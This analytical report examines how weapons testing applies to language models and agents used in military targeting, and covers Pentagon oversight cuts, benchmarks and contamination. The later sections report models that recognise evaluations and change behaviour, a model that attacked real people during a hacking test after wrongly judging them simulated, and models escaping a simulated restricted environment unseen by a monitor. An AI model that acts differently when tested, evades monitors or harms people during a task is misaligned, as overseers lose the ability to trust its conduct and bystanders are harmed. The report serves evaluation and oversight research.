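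One CNAS proposal would speed up testing by adapting safety rules to uncrewed drones. The existing rules were developed for crewed aircraft, where testing poses a different risk to life. Adapted rules could let testers fly more trials and push a drone closer to failure, where they learn most about its limits, though the risk to people on the ground would remain.

*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials said that AI projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. The projects GAO surveyed included target recognition and a system for seeing through camouflage.

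### The cuts at DOT&E

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. The office lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The cuts included many of the action officers who assess individual weapons. The office also lost its senior deputy directors, though GAO notes that it gained a technical director and a branch for space and strategic warfare.

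GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), based on an audit that ended in June, concluded that the cuts limit how deeply and broadly DOT&E can oversee testing. Breaking Defense reports that the auditors also warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

The problem is greatest for programs on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track for building and fielding prototypes. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E received $10.6 million to oversee more of these programs. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The services can still test the rest, but then the organization that wants the weapon also judges the result. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee such programs.

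GAO also raised a concern about DOT&E's reliance on a contractor's repository for digital test data, and suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own. An evaluator needs test records from old programs to notice that a new recognizer has the same weakness as an earlier one.

### Speed against independent testing

The US government argues that it should move faster because rivals are already fielding military AI and earlier administrations slowed its adoption with what the White House memorandum calls "undue bureaucracy". It also argues that AI can make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians. If that is true of a particular system, delaying it also means more deaths. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said that a policy on this technology could be out of date in six months.

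The Pentagon has continued to set short deadlines. Hegseth plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programs together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memo calls for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Under the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing authority if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. However, the department missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, according to War on the Rocks.

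Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, objected to a hasty rewrite of Directive 3000.09. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force. In response to such concerns, a defense official told NOTUS that the directive keeps a human operator in the loop. That describes the directive poorly, because it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and has an approval process for weapons that select their own targets.

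Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried than Gallego and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders do have a strong reason to avoid weapons that fail, but they can want a reliable weapon without knowing whether they have one. The Army wanted Patriot to work, yet it never tested its assumption that operators would catch the software's errors.

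Testing currently slows programs down. In a December 2025 report, GAO found that problems discovered in testing had contributed to delays, and argued that testers could speed up delivery by getting involved earlier. A fault in the training data takes little time to fix while developers are still collecting images. If the operational test finds it three years later, the test will appear to have caused the delay. Such delays are a good reason to involve testers earlier, but not to reduce their number.

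Congress was considering firmer rules over the summer. A Senate committee's defense bill would write the directive's review process into law and create a database of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. The Senate bill would also require DOT&E to ensure that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds.

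## Which of these practices carry over to language models and agents used in targeting

ATR evaluators developed their methods for software that picks a label from a short list. The Pentagon now also uses language models in targeting. A language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to respond to almost any written request. An agent is a language model connected to other software, so it can search a database or run a program, read the result and take another step without new instructions.

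In the Iran campaign, Claude helped generate and rank targets as part of the Maven Smart System. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Maven that puts the pace as high as 5,000 targets in a day. In June, the Marine Corps added a tool for operational reports to Maven (Terrill, 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*). The same month, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) described a planned use of agents. By September, more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

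Some of these jobs are much easier to test than others. Suppose a model compares a target record with recent reports on the site and answers "current", "out of date" or "can't tell". Evaluators can find out which of the three answers is right. It is harder to test a model that uses everything known about an area to propose what to strike first, because it can produce any text and experienced officers may disagree about whether the proposal is good.

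### Listing the operating conditions

For the record checker, evaluators can list conditions much as MSTAR's engineers did:

| Condition for a radar recognizer | Rough equivalent for the record checker |
|---|---|
| Viewing angle | Length and order of the documents |
| Variant of the vehicle | The same facts in different words |
| Partial concealment | Missing pages or dates |
| Clutter | Reports about other sites |
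| Decoys | A false report planted by the enemy |

Testers should also vary these conditions together, because a model might handle a long file and a false report separately but miss a false report in a long file. Five conditions with two levels each make 32 combinations, and 40 cases of each would take 1,280 files. Software can assemble many of those files from parts, which is far cheaper than collecting radar data on tanks from an aircraft.

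General models have trouble with small changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When a family counted only if the model answered all its variants correctly on repeated tries, the average fell to 85.8 percent. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

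These scores suggest that evaluators should ask each question several times and in several forms. They don't estimate the error rate in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions whose original version at least one model got wrong in an earlier trial. Even a small error rate matters when a target file depends on many facts. If a file depends on ten facts and a model reads each correctly 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, it gets all ten right in only 74 percent of files.

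A radar evaluator can measure how far a test is from the training data, since 30 degrees is farther from 15 than 17 is. Nobody has a comparable scale for intelligence reports, and a buyer of a commercial model may not know what text it was trained on. In that case, the model's evaluator can't tell whether a good score shows accuracy on familiar material or robustness on new material.

The planner's conditions don't fit on a short list. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) sorts military decisions into 12 categories and tests 21 commercial models with 519 questions based on military law and doctrine. The categories are a useful guide to the subjects, but they average only 43 questions each. By the rule of three, a model that answered all 43 correctly could still have an error rate as high as about 7 percent. *WARBENCH* (2026) argues that tests create false confidence if they leave out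 targeting, rules of engagement and the weighing of civilian harm. Adding those subjects fills an obvious gap, but it doesn't identify the circumstances in which a model that knows the rules will misapply them.

Agents make the problem worse because their earlier choices affect the conditions they face later. An agent that chooses among three searches at each of ten steps can take 59,049 routes through the same database, and each route leaves it with different information for the next choice.

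### Withholding the test data

An evaluator of radar software can keep the test images locked away, but a language model may have learned from a large part of the public internet, including published tests, their answers and discussions of both. Researchers call this contamination, and it can raise a score even when nobody intends to cheat.

Suppose evaluators wanted to test whether the record checker would have caught the outdated entry for the school in Minab. A model trained on text from the summer of 2026 could recognize the name from news reports and answer correctly without comparing the record with anything. The evaluators would therefore have to build an equivalent file about an invented site.

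*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test models on mission analysis, the stage of US military planning in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises set in real places, each with ten to twelve documents. None of the text was on the public internet, so no model could have memorized it. The researchers have since released all of it, so others can check their work, but later models may train on it. Kelly and colleagues, by contrast, published only about a fifth of their questions.

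Using new documents helps prevent a model from passing a test with memorized answers, but it may still benefit from familiar patterns. If the same contractor writes every fictional crisis, developers can train the model on similar ones, much as MSTAR's developers could learn from repeated evaluation reports. Sending a withheld test to a model on a company's servers gives the company a copy, so the armed force should run such tests on its own computers or forbid the company to keep the test.

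### Removing the object of interest

Blacking out the vehicle in radar images showed how much a classifier could learn from the grass around it. The equivalent test for the record checker is to delete the evidence that the correct answer depends on and leave the rest of the file unchanged.

Suppose the model correctly labels 90 of 100 outdated records when each file includes a report of a recent change. Evaluators then delete that report and every reference to it, so the right answer becomes "can't tell". If the model still answers "out of date" for 60 of the 100, it is relying on some other cue. Perhaps all the outdated records in the test came from one old database with an unusual layout. Evaluators can check by putting current records in the same layout and seeing whether the model labels them out of date.

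A model may also make up an answer when the evidence is missing. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which, in the worst result, a model invented answers about nonexistent things 94 percent of the time. That result predates the current models, but the test is easy to repeat. Evaluators could ask for a summary of activity at a base that doesn't exist and count how often the model describes activity there.

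The comparison with radar fails because context is often legitimate evidence. Grass has nothing to do with whether a vehicle is a T-72, but a guarded fence is weak evidence that a building is military. So a planner that does better than chance with the main evidence removed may be reasoning sensibly. Evaluators have to judge how strongly the remaining evidence supports a conclusion and whether the model's confidence falls accordingly. They also can't delete what the model learned in training, which is another reason to use invented sites.

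### Measuring errors against mission cost

The record checker raises a false alarm when it labels a current record "out of date", which wastes an analyst's time. If it misses a record that is out of date, a school can stay on a target list. Evaluators can count both kinds of error per 1,000 records and set a separate limit for each, as they would for a detector.

Open-ended text is harder to score because its worst fault may be an omission. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out a school's playground. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had experts write 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for their fictional crises, and the best of 20 models satisfied 62 percent. Across 16 of the models, the success rate for useful points was 58 percent when one document stated the answer, 49 percent when the model had to combine facts, and 33 percent when it had to infer something that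 no document stated. About 60 percent of the failures on such points were plain omissions.

The benchmark weights each point by its importance:

$$S=\frac{\text{weight of useful points made}-\text{weight of harmful errors}}{\text{total weight of useful points}}$$

A critical point adds 9 to the score, and a critical error subtracts 9. The benchmark defines a critical error as one that partial credit must not offset, yet one more critical point offsets it. That may be acceptable for comparing models. For targeting, evaluators would do better to set a separate limit on critical errors, so that an otherwise thorough plan can't make up for proposing a protected site as a target.

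They would also have to agree on what counts as an error. MSTAR's team knew which tank it had parked in the field. When four trained planners graded the same 190 points for MA-Bench, they split two against two on 26 of them. Their overall agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42 on a scale defined by

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If chance alone would produce agreement half of the time, 0.42 means that two planners agree on about 71 percent of points.

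A language model graded the full set of answers. It agreed with the planners about as well as they agreed with each other, except on harmful errors. In the 22 gradings of critical errors where a majority of the planners agreed, the model found an error in about ten and the planners in about two. The planners blamed confusing wording in their notes, and the researchers later corrected 13 items. The published count of three to five harmful errors per answer could still be too high.

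Harm to the mission also has to be measured in actual operations. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence to support advocates' claims that Maven has made targeting more accurate and less harmful. A rise in deaths doesn't by itself show that the software was responsible, since the number and type of strikes can change at the same time. To separate these effects, investigators would need to compare error rates per strike on similar targets with and without the software.

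### Models that recognize a test

A vehicle classifier gives the same output for the same image in a laboratory and in an aircraft, but a language model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as an implausibly tidy file, and respond differently. Keeping the test questions secret doesn't prevent this, because a model can detect that it is being tested even when the questions are new to it.

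Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96 percent of runs, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Considering this does not necessarily change what a model does, but Anthropic's own audit found signs inside the model, in 43 percent of transcripts, that test awareness had shaped a choice. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimated how the choices had changed.

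*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model that recognizes a test may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Research on how much this matters is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise did. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment (a judgment of whether a model behaves as intended) because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which examined 37 open models, recommends that researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured, because recognizing a test and changing behavior in response are separate abilities.

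In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake during an AISI test of hacking skills, when it tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

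This matters for armed forces because they rehearse constantly, and an exercise can look almost exactly like an operation. Evaluators can run each case twice, labeled once as an exercise and once as a live mission, and count how often the answers differ. A small difference would be reassuring only if the "live" version was convincing. Evaluators can also run a model on real incoming reports without letting anyone act on its output, though staff would then have to work out the correct answers themselves. A third option requires access to the model's internals. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

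### How much assurance is possible

The case for relying on ATR-style testing is that assurance always concerns a stated use. An armed force that wants Claude to flag old records needs to show only that Claude does this reliably. It can restrict the questions, accept only three answers, and test the restricted system on a few thousand new files. Other software can enforce those limits however capable the model is.

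But software can't control what people do with an answer. Staff who see "current" beside a record may skip the check they would otherwise make, and the tests would have measured the model but not its effect on the strike. Test results also go out of date. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon's AI strategy requires it to adopt frontier models, the most advanced available, within 30 days of release, and each new model would have to be tested again. Testing a narrow use is therefore much more convincing when the model adds a check than when it replaces one.

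Others conclude that nobody can yet assure a general model for targeting. The AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. The planner's evaluators have no full list of conditions and no agreed answers, and they can't be sure that the planner will behave in use as it did in the test. They would also need about 3,000 independent cases without a grave error to show that such errors occur in fewer than one plan in 1,000. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues estimate that a planning team needs a week or more to write a single mission analysis. At a week each, one team would need nearly 58 years to write human answers to all 3,000 cases for comparison.

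The best reply is that human staffs have never met this standard either. People let the Minab record go out of date, and MA-Bench has no human scores, so we can't conclude from its 62 percent that models plan worse than officers. An armed force could reasonably ask whether a staff makes fewer grave errors with the model than without it. Answering that requires a controlled comparison, and the reply is a good argument for running one. Until someone does, it gives little support for letting a model choose targets.

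A different response is to shift much of the effort from testing beforehand to monitoring in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* makes this case. Anthropic saw its model's most worrying behavior only in monitored use inside the company, after a 24-hour review. The institute still considers testing before release necessary but would put more weight on gradual deployment, live data, incident handling and repeated authorization. Real use includes conditions that nobody thought to list, which is also why the National Academies committee wanted the Air Force to keep monitoring its models after fielding.

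But monitoring has to find errors before they do harm. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 targets in a day, ten of them wrong, and reviewers check a random 50. About 60 percent of the time, their sample will include none of the wrong targets. If the review comes after the strikes, even a reviewer who catches every error can only prevent later ones.

Automated monitors could check every proposal, but AISI has found that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, describes a test in which models tried to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. The developer's safeguards were off. In the least protected version, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for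 earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. But a model can propose a wrong target without misbehaving. If a database lists a school as a barracks, the model's actions and reasoning can look normal, and the monitor needs separate, current information about the building to catch the error. Getting that information takes time, and a tool that offers new targets within seconds saves that time only if someone is willing to skip the check.
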